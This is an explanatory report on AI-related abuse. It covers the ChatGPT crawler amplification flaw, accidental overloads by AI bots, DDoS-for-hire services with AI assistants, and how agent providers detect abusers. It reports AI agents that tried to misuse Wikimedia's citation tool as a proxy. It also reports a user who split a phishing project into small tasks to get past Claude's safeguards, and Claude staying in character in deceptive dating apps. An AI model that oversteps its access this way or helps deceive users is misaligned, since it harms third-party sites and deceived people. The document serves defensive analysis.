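The effect of this takedown is harder to judge because Microsoft's quarterly figures end in June. The arrests may deter other sellers or delay a relaunch, which seizing websites alone would not do. But they did not close the market, since Abnormal AI's count of messages linked to Athena StealthRoute runs into October.

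## The ChatGPT crawler flaw and denial of service

An attacker can force a website offline with traffic alone, without having to deceive anyone as in phishing, and companies that run AI services can generate a lot of traffic. In January 2025 Benjamin Flesch, a security researcher in Germany, reported that one request to a ChatGPT interface could make OpenAI's servers send thousands of requests to a website of the sender's choice.

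### How one request became thousands

ChatGPT uses a crawler, a program that loads web pages automatically, to fetch the pages it cites in its answers. The interface that Flesch examined accepted a list of web addresses, and the crawler then requested all of them at once. According to Flesch's advisory, which the AI Incident Database (2025) reproduces, OpenAI's software did not check for repeated addresses or limit the length of the list or the number of connections it opened to one website. *How ChatGPT accidentally became a DDoS weapon* (2025), by Qrator Labs, a company that sells protection against such attacks, says the interface reportedly needed no login. Without a login, OpenAI would have had no account to suspend for misuse.

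According to the news site The Register, quoted by Qrator Labs, one request to OpenAI could become "20 to 5,000 or more requests" to the target every second. This is the best-known figure for the amplification. Flesch's published demonstration made only 50 requests to a placeholder address. The figure of 5,000 is therefore an estimate of what the interface would have allowed, and nobody has published a measurement at that scale.

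Counting requests also overstates the method's efficiency, because the attacker had to send the list of addresses. If each address were 60 bytes, a list of 5,000 would be 300 kilobytes. If each of the crawler's requests were 500 bytes, the target would receive 2.5 megabytes, about eight times as much data as the attacker sent. Producing 5,000 pages would burden the target more than receiving that data, which makes this an application-layer attack in CISA's terms.

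Flesch rated the flaw 8.6 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale for the severity of software flaws. An attacker could exploit it over the internet with little difficulty, no special privileges and no action by a victim. It exposed no data, but it could make a website unavailable. The score would have been 7.5 if CVSS did not rate a flaw higher for harming a system other than the one that contains it. The score comes from Flesch's own advisory, though CyberScoop's *‘Severe’ bug in ChatGPT’s API could be used to DDoS websites* makes it sound like an outside assessment by saying the flaw "was assigned" it. The score doesn't estimate how likely an attack was.

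The flood of requests came from ordinary code that worked through a list, and did not depend on a language model. There was a model somewhere behind the interface, since Flesch got the interface to answer a question when it should only have fetched pages. But a link-preview tool could have had the same flaw, and training the model to refuse harmful requests would not have helped, since the attacker never had to ask it for anything.

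### Reporting the flaw

Flesch tried to report the flaw through nine channels: five at OpenAI, three at Microsoft, which owned the servers, and one at Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic to ChatGPT's website. By 10 January nobody had fixed or acknowledged it. An email to OpenAI's published security address got a reply that the mailbox was no longer in use. Emails to the support and privacy addresses got replies, apparently written by AI, that referred Flesch to an FAQ page. Microsoft answered one form with "case closed". The platform that handles Cloudflare's reports closed Flesch's report as merely informative and refused to forward it.

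OpenAI disabled the interface later that month, and Flesch confirmed that the demonstration no longer worked. CyberScoop reported that, by his account, the companies ignored or dismissed his reports until the press covered the flaw. The whole affair took less than a month, which is quick for a software flaw. Researchers often give a company about 90 days before publishing the details of a flaw, but Flesch published them on 10 January, while the interface still worked. This probably hastened the fix, but it also meant that anybody could have copied the demonstration for some days.

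The unanswered reports also matter because the owner of a website under attack would have had to use the same channels, with less technical evidence and less time.

### Why a site might hesitate to block the traffic

An ordinary DDoS attack comes from a botnet, but this traffic would have come from OpenAI's crawler on Microsoft's cloud, through about 20 IP addresses at a time. The attacker's address would not have appeared in the target's logs.

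Qrator Labs is only partly right to conclude that the target would have struggled to defend itself because the requests looked legitimate. Twenty addresses are far easier to block than thousands, and the log in Flesch's advisory shows that the crawler identified itself by name. The difficulty would have been commercial, because blocking the crawler also turns away people who are asking ChatGPT about the site at that moment. Mathur and King (2025) point out in *AI Bots in Q2 2025*, a summary of traffic seen by the network company Fastly, that appearing in AI answers can bring a site visitors.

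Some owners have decided this benefit is too small to matter. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) describes how the owner of a database of charity donors blocked an Amazon crawler that read 117,000 pages a day and had never sent the site a visitor.

OpenAI could stop the traffic much more easily than any target could. It ended the danger to every website by disabling one interface, whereas a botnet has no single interface that anyone can disable.

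### Whether anyone used it

Flesch reported a flaw and demonstrated it, but neither CyberScoop nor Qrator Labs described an attack on a real website. Qrator Labs wrote throughout about what attackers "could have" done.

This is less reassuring than it seems, because an affected owner would have seen a burst of visits from ChatGPT's crawler and might have blamed OpenAI for clumsy software. Only OpenAI could have traced the burst to someone's list. CyberScoop asked OpenAI and Microsoft for comment, but its article contains no reply from either.

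### Three missing limits

Flesch recommended filtering out duplicates, capping the length of the list and limiting the rate of requests, according to SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT API vulnerability could enable large-scale DDoS attacks, security researcher warns* (2025).

Removing duplicates would reduce an address repeated 5,000 times to a single request, but it wouldn't reduce the number of requests to 5,000 different pages on the same website. Qrator Labs therefore proposed that the crawler treat all addresses on one domain as a single target, or at least slow its requests to that domain.

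Limiting the number of addresses in the list works no matter how the addresses differ. Qrator Labs suggested a limit of 10 or 20. With a limit of 20, an attacker could still turn one request into 20, but the previous maximum was 5,000. Honest users would rarely notice the limit because few answers cite more than 20 pages.

The strictest of these controls is a limit on requests per target. If the service sends each website at most one request per list, the calculation becomes

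amplification = requests reaching the target ÷ requests the attacker sends = 1 ÷ 1 = 1

| Limit in force | Same address listed 5,000 times | 5,000 pages on one website |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Remove identical addresses | 1 | 5,000 |
| At most 20 addresses per list | 20 | 20 |
| One request per website per list | 1 | 1 |

At an amplification of one, each list sent to OpenAI produces one request to the target. The attacker gains no extra volume, but the crawler still hides where the attack began, and someone who sent 100 lists a second could still direct 100 requests a second at the target. To prevent that, the service has to limit the total requests per second that all its users can send to each website, regardless of how many lists they submit.

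A shared limit on requests can block legitimate users, because thousands of people may ask about the same news article within minutes. The service can avoid this by loading the article once and using that copy for everyone, which also reduces traffic to the publisher's site. Reusing a copy works badly for pages that change constantly or differ between visitors.

### Counting what leaves an agent service

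Any agent that loads pages on request can multiply traffic in the same way. A user who types one sentence asking for the cheapest flight may set off dozens of page loads, and a browser fetches images and scripts along with each page. A rate limit on the user's instructions protects the agent provider's servers but does little to limit the load on other people's, so the provider also has to count the agent's outgoing requests.

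A limit on requests per target works equally well against a malicious user, a hijacked agent and a malfunction. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that public statistics showed agents requesting a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times. A researcher linked the activity to OpenAI's agents. A modest limit per page would have stopped the repetition early, whatever its cause.

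A website should have some influence on how fast a crawler can send it requests, since a rate that a large newspaper's site would handle easily can overwhelm a volunteer's server. EFF, a digital rights group, asks people who run scrapers (programs that copy content from websites) to obey any crawling rate a site publishes and to let the site's owner request a lower one. A malicious person running a private scraper would ignore EFF's requests, but a malicious user of someone else's agent service can't override limits the provider enforces.

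### Sites that crawlers overloaded by accident

AI companies' bots also overload websites without anyone exploiting a flaw, and were doing so before Flesch's report. Mathur and King distinguish crawlers, which gather pages in bulk, from fetchers, which load a page when a user asks about it. Fetchers made up about 20% of the AI bot traffic that Fastly saw between April and July 2025, and OpenAI's bots sent 98% of fetcher requests. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that one fetcher peaked at 39,000 requests a minute to a single site, with effects like a DDoS attack but no malicious intent. That rate is 650 requests a second, about an eighth of the top figure published for Flesch's flaw. Fastly sells tools for managing bots, so it has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

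Website owners often call this an attack. *What just happened to TheNumbers.com should worry us all* (Follows, 2026) collects several such complaints. Triplegangers, a seven-person company that sells 3D scans, was knocked offline by OpenAI's bot during business hours, and its chief executive called this "basically a DDoS attack". The founder of SourceHut, which hosts software projects, reported dozens of brief outages a week. The effect on visitors is the same as in a deliberate attack, but a scraper's operator wants the site's pages and can't get them while the site is down.

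Such accidents happen partly because bots and people read different pages. A website can keep copies of its popular pages and send them out with little work, while a page that nobody has opened for months takes more. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots accounted for about 35% of its page views but at least 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic, according to Follows. Search Engine Journal describes a similar problem with shopping carts, which a shop's server has to process from scratch each time.

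Weinberg, in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, found that bots had disrupted many, but not all, online collections of museums, libraries and archives. The bots tended to arrive in bursts from many addresses, and most institutions noticed only when their service suffered. Small sites continue to struggle. Girdwood (2026), in *Tabletop news portal EN World fights server slowdowns under 90,000 AI bots*, reports that the gaming news site EN World slowed down in September 2026 while 90,000 bots copied its archives.

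Crawlers probably cause much more of this than agents do. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) cites the security company Human Security's finding that AI-driven traffic nearly tripled in 2025, while agents remained a tiny percentage of it. Fortune (2026) reported Cloudflare's widely quoted figure that bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026, but this covers every kind of bot, including ordinary search engines, so it doesn't show how much harm AI agents do.

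### Two outages in 2026

The Numbers, a film statistics website, went offline on 5 March 2026. Its founder, Bruce Nash, told Follows that people made up only 10% of its traffic and that a large increase, which he attributed to AI agents, had begun around December 2025. The team had been spending about 90% of its time keeping the site running. After the servers collapsed, the team found that some bots had been reading ordinary pages while others had been looking for a way in.

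The search for a way into the site looks deliberate. The betting platform Polymarket settles wagers on films' opening weekends with figures from The Numbers, so anyone who saw them early could profit. Follows says that the cause of the collapse "remains an open question", but later concludes that a financially motivated intruder took the site down "in all likelihood". The evidence supports only the first statement. An intruder who wanted early figures every week needed the site to keep running, so the outage may have been unintended even if the search was deliberate.

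The other outage affected Wikidata, the free database of facts behind Wikipedia. In May 2026, half of the outside queries to its public query service timed out, and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). In October, the Wikimedia Foundation said that agents had sent the service hundreds of thousands of queries. The foundation "believes" that OpenAI ran the agents and says only that their traffic "may have contributed" to the outage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). Novaknown compares the queries to questions typed into a search box, but at a volume no person could reach. This suggests that the agents were looking up facts without adequate limits rather than trying to take the service down.

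The foundation's investigation also found something similar to the flaw Flesch reported. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the agents made edits intended to misuse a citation tool as a proxy that would fetch data from other websites for them. They also tried and failed to use Wikimedia's public note-taking tool in the same way. If either attempt had worked on a large scale, the other websites would have received requests from Wikimedia, which few of them would want to block.

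## DDoS-for-hire services with AI interfaces

People who want to knock a website offline can rent the traffic from a DDoS-for-hire service, known as a "booter" or "stresser". In its February 2026 report *Unmasking the Swarm*, the network security company NETSCOUT says some of these services now have AI assistants that take orders in plain language.

### How the market works

Akamai, a company that delivers web traffic and sells protection against attacks, describes DDoS-for-hire services in *Apps, APIs, and DDoS 2026* (2026). Someone with technical skill builds or rents a botnet, then opens a website that sells attacks of different types, strengths and durations. A customer picks one, enters the target's address and pays, usually in cryptocurrency. The attack starts automatically within minutes. Some customers want to force a competitor offline, some demand money to stop, and others want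 to distract a company while they break into it.

*DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that one well-known service charged between €25 and €19,999 and had more than 550,000 users, though some may have registered without buying anything.

Customers of these services needed little skill even before AI assistants were added, because they could order an attack by filling in a form. As with rented phishing kits, the ready-made service accounts for most of the reduction in the skill required. The assistant lets customers describe the same order in a sentence instead of using the form.

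### What NETSCOUT observed and what it inferred

NETSCOUT counted 8,088,463 DDoS attacks in 203 countries and territories between July and December 2025, about as many as in the previous six months. The largest reached 30 terabits per second. NETSCOUT calls attacks of this scale "demonstration attacks" and says in its summary, *How Botnet-Driven DDoS Attacks Evolved in 2H 2025*, that they remain rare. The figures come from the company's own monitoring of internet traffic.

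NETSCOUT provides much less evidence on AI. Its one concrete example is an assistant built into a stresser website. According to NETSCOUT, a customer can state what to disrupt and when, and the assistant can then examine the target, choose the technical settings and suggest changes if the attempt fails. This is plausible, since language models are good at turning a request into the settings of a form. But NETSCOUT does not report testing the assistant, say how many customers used it, or link any of the eight million attacks to it. NETSCOUT also concludes that AI has become an "operational reality" in DDoS attacks and that assistants remove "nearly all remaining friction", but these are inferences.

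The number of attacks stayed level, though it should have risen if assistants had brought in many unskilled newcomers. That doesn't rule out an effect, because few services may have had an assistant by then. The number rose later. *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks* (Gibson, 2026) reports that NETSCOUT recorded more than 9.1 million attacks in the first half of 2026, about 12% more than in the previous half-year. *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists the drivers as botnets, attack-for-hire services and residential proxies, which route traffic through household internet connections.

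NETSCOUT sells protection against DDoS attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. In July 2026 it doubled the capacity of one of its services to 33 terabits per second. *Netscout doubles DDoS defense capacity to counter AI-driven botnets* (Kerner, 2026) presented the increase as a response to AI.

### The 219% rise in forum mentions

NETSCOUT supports its argument with a 219% increase in mentions of malicious AI tools on underground channels. It names no source or period, but the number almost certainly comes from KELA's *2025 AI Threat Report* (2025), by a company that monitors cybercrime forums. KELA also reported the 52% rise in discussion of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's restrictions, that NETSCOUT quotes in the same sentence. KELA counted 1,632 mentions of malicious AI tools in 2023 and 5,214 in 2024:

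5,214 ÷ 1,632 − 1 ≈ 2.19, or 219%

The increase therefore happened before the half-year that NETSCOUT's report covers. The increase is also in discussion of AI tools for every kind of crime, with no separate count for DDoS.

Mentions don't reliably show how widely the tools are used, because they presumably include advertisements, questions and complaints. KELA found that many of the tools on sale were scams, and described a ransomware group mocking one seller. Its evidence on DDoS consists mainly of a forum user who shared attack code and a group of political hackers who said AI helped their botnet get past defences. Such groups want to look formidable, so their claims are weak evidence.

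NETSCOUT also refers to "dark-web" language models, which suggests that criminals have built their own. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* found that by the end of 2025 most of what was sold on the market was jailbroken access to commercial models. If a stresser's assistant uses such access, the model's provider could close the account behind it, but customers could still order attacks through the form.

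### Whether other companies credit AI

Cloudflare (2026) reported blocking 23.2 million network-layer attacks, which target a connection rather than a particular program, in the first half of the year. Of these, 935 exceeded one terabit per second, with 130 in the first quarter and 805 in the second. Cloudflare linked patterns in the attacks to the wars in Iran and Ukraine, the World Cup and a NATO summit in Turkey, but did not mention AI as a cause.

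The third quarter is a better test because most of the growth was in the kind of cheap, short attacks that for-hire services sell. Cloudflare (2026) blocked 18.2 million network-layer attacks that quarter, about three times as many as a year earlier, and again did not mention AI. This is only weak evidence that AI played no part, because an attack ordered through an AI assistant would look the same in the traffic reaching Cloudflare's network as one ordered through a form.

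Akamai reported that application-layer attacks rose by 104% between 2023 and 2025, largely because botnets make them easier to launch, "especially with the help of AI technology". It gave no figure for how many attacks involved AI.

Other parts of Akamai's report make it less likely that AI plays a large role. Its chart of daily application-layer attacks runs into the tens of billions, so Akamai is presumably counting individual requests. A bigger botnet would raise that number even if no new attackers appeared. Akamai also says that many of these attacks come from cheap, basic bots that send requests without studying the target, whereas an AI assistant is supposed to study the target, among other things. Overall, Akamai thinks that AI reinforces existing weaknesses and that companies should concentrate on basic defences.

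| Source | Period | Change reported | Does it credit AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NETSCOUT | Second half of 2025 | Number of attacks steady | Yes, for making attacks easier to launch |
| Cloudflare | First half of 2026 | Attacks over 1 terabit per second up sixfold between quarters | No |
| Cloudflare | Third quarter of 2026 | Network-layer attacks up 208% in a year | No |
| Akamai | 2023 to 2025 | Application-layer attacks up 104% | Partly, without measuring it |

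Companies see different networks and disagree about whether attacks are becoming more common. Woollacott (2026) reports in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* that the security company Link11 saw 42% fewer attacks on European organisations in the first half of 2026, although the attacks were more intense.

### Why botnets determine the force of an attack

Aisuru, the botnet behind the 30-terabit attacks, consisted of compromised household devices such as routers and cameras. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), it appeared in late 2024 and was breaking records by mid-2025. In October 2025, its operators used it to start Kimwolf, a related botnet that could also infect devices behind a home's router.

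For a direct flood, the calculation is simple:

traffic = number of devices × upload speed of each

Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets had together infected more than three million devices. If three million devices each sent 10 megabits per second, which many home connections can manage, they would produce 30 terabits per second. No single attack would have used every device, so those that took part probably sent more than 10 megabits per second each.

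A language model changes neither number in the formula. A beginner with a perfect assistant and 10,000 such devices could send 100 gigabits per second, 1/300 of the record, but one with access to a botnet the size of Aisuru could come close to the record by filling in a form. Some attacks also use badly configured servers, which send large replies to a forged return address, but this traffic too comes from other people's machines.

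Attacks far smaller than 30 terabits per second can take down most targets. Cloudflare found that about 97% of network-layer attacks in the first half of 2026 stayed below 500 megabits per second, and it says 100 megabits per second can overwhelm a website. Fifty devices sending 10 megabits per second each would reach 500. For the owner of a small website, more people being able to order an attack could therefore matter more than a new record for attack size.

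AI could indirectly make attacks more powerful by helping botnet operators find new flaws and infect more devices. Akamai lists this as one use of AI, and NETSCOUT mentions criminals who used ChatGPT to improve a program that looks for vulnerable devices. But NETSCOUT also found that botnets were still spreading by guessing passwords and through flaws dating back to 2015. Operators have less need for new flaws while many old devices remain unprotected.

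Skill can matter more in application-layer attacks because some requests take a website far more work to handle than others. Good advice from a model could help an attacker do more damage in such an attack with the same botnet, but neither NETSCOUT nor Akamai has measured this effect.

The botnets' dependence on household devices also helps defenders. NETSCOUT says that devices infected by Aisuru and similar botnets cannot forge their addresses, so an internet provider can trace the traffic to a particular customer. Providers have reason to do this because outgoing attacks of more than one terabit per second have damaged their equipment and disrupted service for other subscribers.

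### Changing an attack while it is under way

Akamai describes an attack that switched between flooding one customer's connection and overloading its applications. Akamai says attackers increasingly use AI to adapt in real time, but gives no evidence that AI controlled this attack. A person or an ordinary script could also check whether a website was still working and switch methods if it was.

The assistant NETSCOUT describes makes suggestions after an attempt has failed, so it would mostly help a customer plan the next attack. Customers would rarely have time to consult it during an attack. Cloudflare found that about 91% of network-layer attacks in the first half of 2026 ended within ten minutes. Software that adjusted the traffic without consulting the customer could react in time, but automated defences can also react that quickly.

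### Police action and the market's recovery

Police have targeted the operators, botnets and customers of these services. The main international campaign is Operation PowerOFF. Ciberia's *Takedown of a DDoS-as-a-Service Operation* describes one action led from Poland, and Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* (2026) quotes Europol's account of a much larger one. In a related case, the U.S. Justice Department (2025) charged a man in Oregon with running the Rapper Bot botnet, which NETSCOUT links to more than 3,600 attacks since 2021.

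| Date | What authorities did |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Arrested four administrators and seized nine domains in the Polish-led action |
| August 2025 | Charged the alleged administrator of Rapper Bot |
| March 2026 | Disrupted the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets |
| April 2026 | Took down 53 domains, arrested four people and sent over 75,000 warnings to customers across 21 countries |
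| May 2026 | Arrested the alleged operator of Kimwolf in Canada |
| September 2026 | Seized the domains of NightmareStresser |

The four botnets disrupted in March had issued about 316,000 attack commands in total, according to figures from KrebsOnSecurity. NETSCOUT counted 25 times as many attacks in six months. The two counts may use different definitions of an attack, but the gap suggests that even the most powerful botnets launched a small share of all attacks. Removing them could therefore reduce the largest attacks without much effect on routine ones.

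Even the largest attacks have come back quickly. DigiCert (2025) saw 94% fewer attacks above 100 gigabits per second in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, and attributed the drop to police action. But by mid-2025, the Aisuru botnet was setting records for attack size.

The effect of the March 2026 operation is less clear. Cloudflare suggests it may explain why attacks above one terabit per second fell from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third. But the second quarter began less than two weeks after the operation and had six times as many of these attacks as the first. A change of technique might explain both the rise and the fall. Attacks using one method, which relies on badly configured servers, grew by 580% in the second quarter and almost disappeared in the third, though Cloudflare does not say how many of the largest attacks used it.

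Cloudflare also saw attack traffic decline after April and thought the PowerOFF action that month might be the reason. Any effect on the number of attacks was brief, as the network-layer attacks Cloudflare blocked rose 54%, from about 5,300 an hour in the first half of the year to 8,200 an hour in the third quarter.

These botnets recovered partly because seizing a botnet's control servers does not repair the infected devices. KrebsOnSecurity reported that several newer botnets had copied how Kimwolf spreads and were competing for the same vulnerable devices, so shutting down one botnet can leave more devices for its rivals. Cloudflare found that new variants were active by the third quarter and that one of their attacks, in August, lasted almost 50 hours.

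Websites are easier to replace than botnets. US authorities seized a domain connected to NightmareStresser in 2022, but in April 2026 the service still advertised itself as the "longest-running" of its kind. Markovic (2026), in *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services*, links it to hundreds of thousands of attacks. When the Justice Department announced the September seizure, it declined to say whether anyone had been arrested, so the operators may be free to open another site.

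## How agent providers detect and block abusive users

Agent providers can act against abusive users earlier than police, who usually reach a criminal service after it has built up a customer base. Providers can do this because customers' instructions pass through their systems before any message or traffic reaches a target. They publish rules on what customers may do and enforce them with sign-up checks, usage limits, monitoring, confirmation prompts, suspensions and information sharing with other companies.

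### What the rules forbid

Anthropic's guidance on agents forbids customers to use them for phishing or for overwhelming servers with traffic. It also forbids building websites that imitate legitimate ones, impersonating people without their consent, and running several accounts to avoid detection. The rule on lookalike websites gives the company grounds to act before anyone has been deceived. The guidance's entry on spam mentions only public services, but this isn't a loophole, because Anthropic describes the entries as examples of a broader policy.

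OpenAI prohibits using its tools' output for fraud or scams, according to its February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, and it told SentinelOne that spam also broke its policies. Google's generative AI policy, as revised in December 2024, prohibited spam, phishing and malware, and separately forbade disrupting other people's services. A customer who planned spam, phishing or denial-of-service attacks would break the rules of all three companies.

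### Checks at sign-up

A provider can ask a new customer for a phone number, a payment card or an identity document. These checks work best against spam and denial of service, where an abuser may need many accounts to reach a useful volume. They do less against spear phishing, because one account is enough to deceive a finance department. They also exclude some honest people, such as those who have no payment card or have good reason to stay anonymous.

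Determined groups get large numbers of accounts past ordinary checks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes networks of thousands of accounts opened under false identities. The largest belonged to resellers whose customers included AI companies trying to copy Claude's abilities. Scammers also bought access from resellers. An Iranian user building a phishing portal used free accounts in 16 separate organisations, each with a single member.

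Sign-up details can still help investigators later. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, describes a case in which someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

### Limits on tools and volume

A provider can cap how many emails an agent sends or how many pages it loads, and it can withhold some tools from new accounts. Volume caps limit spam directly. To limit denial-of-service attacks, the provider also has to cap the total requests that all its users send to one website, as the ChatGPT crawler flaw showed. Caps hardly affect spear phishing, since twenty carefully written emails a day is normal for an office worker.

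If the cap applies to each account separately, an abuser can get around it by opening more accounts:

greatest daily volume = number of accounts × daily limit per account

Two of the reseller networks in Anthropic's report show how much this matters. One, which served the Chinese company Alibaba, made nearly three million exchanges on its busiest day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 each. A daily cap of 100 per account would have cut that peak by almost 90%. The other relayed almost 300,000 requests from the Chinese company Moonshot over ten days and had 5,380 accounts. If it spread the requests evenly, each account made fewer than six a day, and any cap low enough to slow it would have been too strict for ordinary customers. The provider would have had to recognise that the accounts were part of the same network.

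Low caps also inconvenience honest customers. An agent working on one programming task may call the model hundreds of times, and a company may have a good reason to email all its customers on the same morning. Providers can reduce the problem by raising the caps for accounts with long, clean records, although this makes old accounts more valuable to thieves.

A provider can limit only the tools it runs. Anthropic found that a hacking group it linked to the Russian state used Claude to register web addresses, set up mail servers and send phishing emails from them. A cap on Claude's own email tools would not have affected those servers.

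### Monitoring requests and accounts

Providers monitor use mainly with classifiers, programs trained to sort text or behaviour into categories such as "probably phishing". A classifier can block a request immediately or refer the account to a human investigator. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber abuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and reports that automated safeguards and investigators both helped find them. Anthropic has since added safeguards to its most capable models that block activities such as ransomware development in real time.

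Monitoring can limit all three abuses, but some are easier to recognise than others. A request for software that floods a server is fairly distinctive, though people who test their own websites make similar requests. Phishing and spam look like ordinary correspondence. Among the 832 accounts, Guru and colleagues found spear phishing about as often in the least dangerous cases as in the most dangerous. A request for a deceptive email is therefore weak evidence of how much harm the user can do.

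Scam messages also appear in harmless conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to carry them out. If a classifier flagged every conversation that contained a scam message, up to three quarters of the flagged users could be potential victims asking for advice.

For this reason, OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging exchanges one by one. A simple calculation shows the advantage. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to a spammer, and that a certain kind of request is twice as likely to come from a spammer as from an honest customer. If each request were independent evidence, then after *n* of them

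odds of abuse = (1 ÷ 9,999) × 2ⁿ

Under the formula, the probability of abuse is about 1 in 5,000 after one request, which is too low to justify any action, but it rises to 9% after ten requests and 99% after twenty. Real evidence builds up more slowly than the formula suggests, because an honest marketing agency also makes the same kind of request repeatedly. An abuser who spread the twenty requests across twenty accounts that the provider could not connect would keep the probability for each account at 1 in 5,000.

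According to Anthropic, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests in the Iranian phishing case, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the project into small web development tasks over several sessions.

Monitoring reduces customers' privacy. Investigators can find a pattern only if the provider keeps records of what customers asked, and some businesses pay for services that keep no records because their documents are medical or legal. Anthropic found that one reseller had used such an arrangement to hide what its customers were doing. As a compromise, a provider could record each account and how much it is used, but not the text, though these records would reveal little about phishing.

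### Why confirmation doesn't stop a malicious user

A confirmation prompt lets the user check an agent's next action before it happens. If the agent has misread an instruction, or if text planted in a web page has hijacked it, the user can see that the action isn't what they wanted and cancel it. The prompt doesn't stop a user who wants to send a phishing email, because they will approve the action they asked for.

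Even against hijacking, a confirmation prompt works only if it shows the real recipient and content and the user reads them. People who approve dozens of routine actions a day tend to stop reading. Frequent prompts also take up the attention an agent is meant to save, so it makes sense to reserve them for actions that are hard to undo.

Approval prompts can slow down a spammer who has to answer them by hand. At five seconds each, approving 10,000 emails would take almost 14 hours, but approving 20 spear phishing emails would take less than two minutes. A single approval might be enough to start a flood of page requests. Customers who build their own software on a model also decide whether it requires human approval. In the Russian operation, automated workflows sent the phishing emails and checked for successful break-ins, while the human operator stepped in mainly to refine them.

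A confirmation prompt could stop a malicious user if it went to someone else for approval. For example, a company might require a manager to approve any mailing to more than a hundred people outside the company, which would make it harder for one employee to misuse the company's agent. This would not help against a criminal who controls the whole account.

### Suspension and shared findings

Closing an account stops whatever runs through it. If an agent service's own servers are flooding a website, the traffic ends at once. But phishing emails already sent and fake pages hosted elsewhere remain. AkiraBot's operator likewise kept the scripts and target lists when OpenAI disabled an API key.

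Suspended users often come back. OpenAI found that large scam centres usually try to restart after a disruption and change some of their habits to avoid being caught again. In May 2026, Anthropic banned a reseller that supplied Claude to biologists in countries it does not serve. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new names. Abusers still lose time and money when they are banned, which probably deters casual spammers more than organised groups.

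A mistaken ban can seriously harm an honest customer. A shop that runs its customer service on one company's model may lose that service overnight, and will need a quick way to reach a person who can reverse the decision. Providers therefore have reason to investigate before they close a large account, even though the delay also helps real abusers.

Providers find some abusers only because another company tells them. After a tip from Meta, OpenAI (2025) began investigating a Cambodian "task scam", in which victims pay to unlock earnings from a fake online job. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, 2026) describes another Cambodian network that OpenAI investigated after a lead from Meta's WhatsApp. OpenAI could see the scammers preparing and translating messages, while WhatsApp could see the accounts that sent them.

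Sharing information about abusive users is most useful against phishing and spam, where one company's model writes a message that another company delivers. Against denial-of-service attacks, it is natural for agent providers to share information with the networks that carry the traffic. Sharing also puts honest users at risk, because someone wrongly identified as abusive by one company could lose accounts at several others without knowing where to appeal.

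### Cases in the companies' threat reports

OpenAI reported disrupting more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Its early cases included romance-scam accounts and comment spam. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes the spam, which apparently came from the Philippines. Anthropic's August 2025 report covered a romance-scam bot. The table shows how some of the better-documented cases were discovered and how far they had progressed.

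| Case | Source | What led the company to it | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task scam, Cambodia | OpenAI, February 2025 | Tip from Meta | The scammers were translating chats with apparent victims |
| Phishing by Chinese-speaking users | OpenAI, October 2025 | Not stated, but the activity matched groups that security companies were tracking | The users had phishing emails ready to send in several languages |
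| Fake dating agency, Cambodia | OpenAI, February 2026 | Not stated | The network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month |
| Fake law firms, Cambodia | OpenAI, February 2026 | Not stated | The FBI had issued a public warning |
| Investment, romance and police-impersonation scams, Cambodia | OpenAI, July 2026 | Lead from WhatsApp | The scammers may have dealt with hundreds of targets |
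| Phishing by a Russian espionage group | Anthropic, September 2026 | Not stated | The group had taken mail records from at least eight organisations |
| Network of deceptive dating apps, China | Anthropic, September 2026 | Not stated, though most accounts had links to reseller networks | At least 25,000 people had talked to AI personas in two weeks |

The reports rarely say when the abuse started or when the company noticed it, so readers can't calculate how long most of these users went undetected. OpenAI dates its bans in the July case only to "earlier this year". The FBI published its warning about the fake law firms in August 2025, six months before OpenAI's report, but OpenAI may have closed the accounts at any time before publication. The table does show that several operations had reached victims before the provider stopped them.

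The dating apps show why detection can be slow. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 apps where users paid to keep chatting, and it told them that everyone there was human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 characters and wrote about 2.36 million messages. The model's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the payments or the deception. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but the model stayed in character.

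These cases can't show how common abuse is or what share of it the providers catch. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel operations. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts, including only those with enough detail to classify. They recorded an 8.6% decrease in phishing between the first and second halves of the year, but criminals could have moved that work to other models, where Anthropic would not see it. The companies also depend heavily on what scammers type about themselves. OpenAI could not verify its figures on victims and losses, and criminals have reason to exaggerate their results to their bosses.

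### From assistance to automation

In October 2025, OpenAI concluded that most offenders were adding AI to methods they already had, and that a growing number used several companies' models. The Chinese-speaking phishing group fits both descriptions. Its members had ChatGPT write polite emails from invented academics and conference organisers, and then adjust the tone and regional vocabulary slightly. They overlooked obvious flaws, such as implausible contact details under the signature. They also researched how the Chinese model DeepSeek might automate mass phishing, though OpenAI could not tell whether they tried this. OpenAI judged that they had gained speed and fluency but no new abilities.

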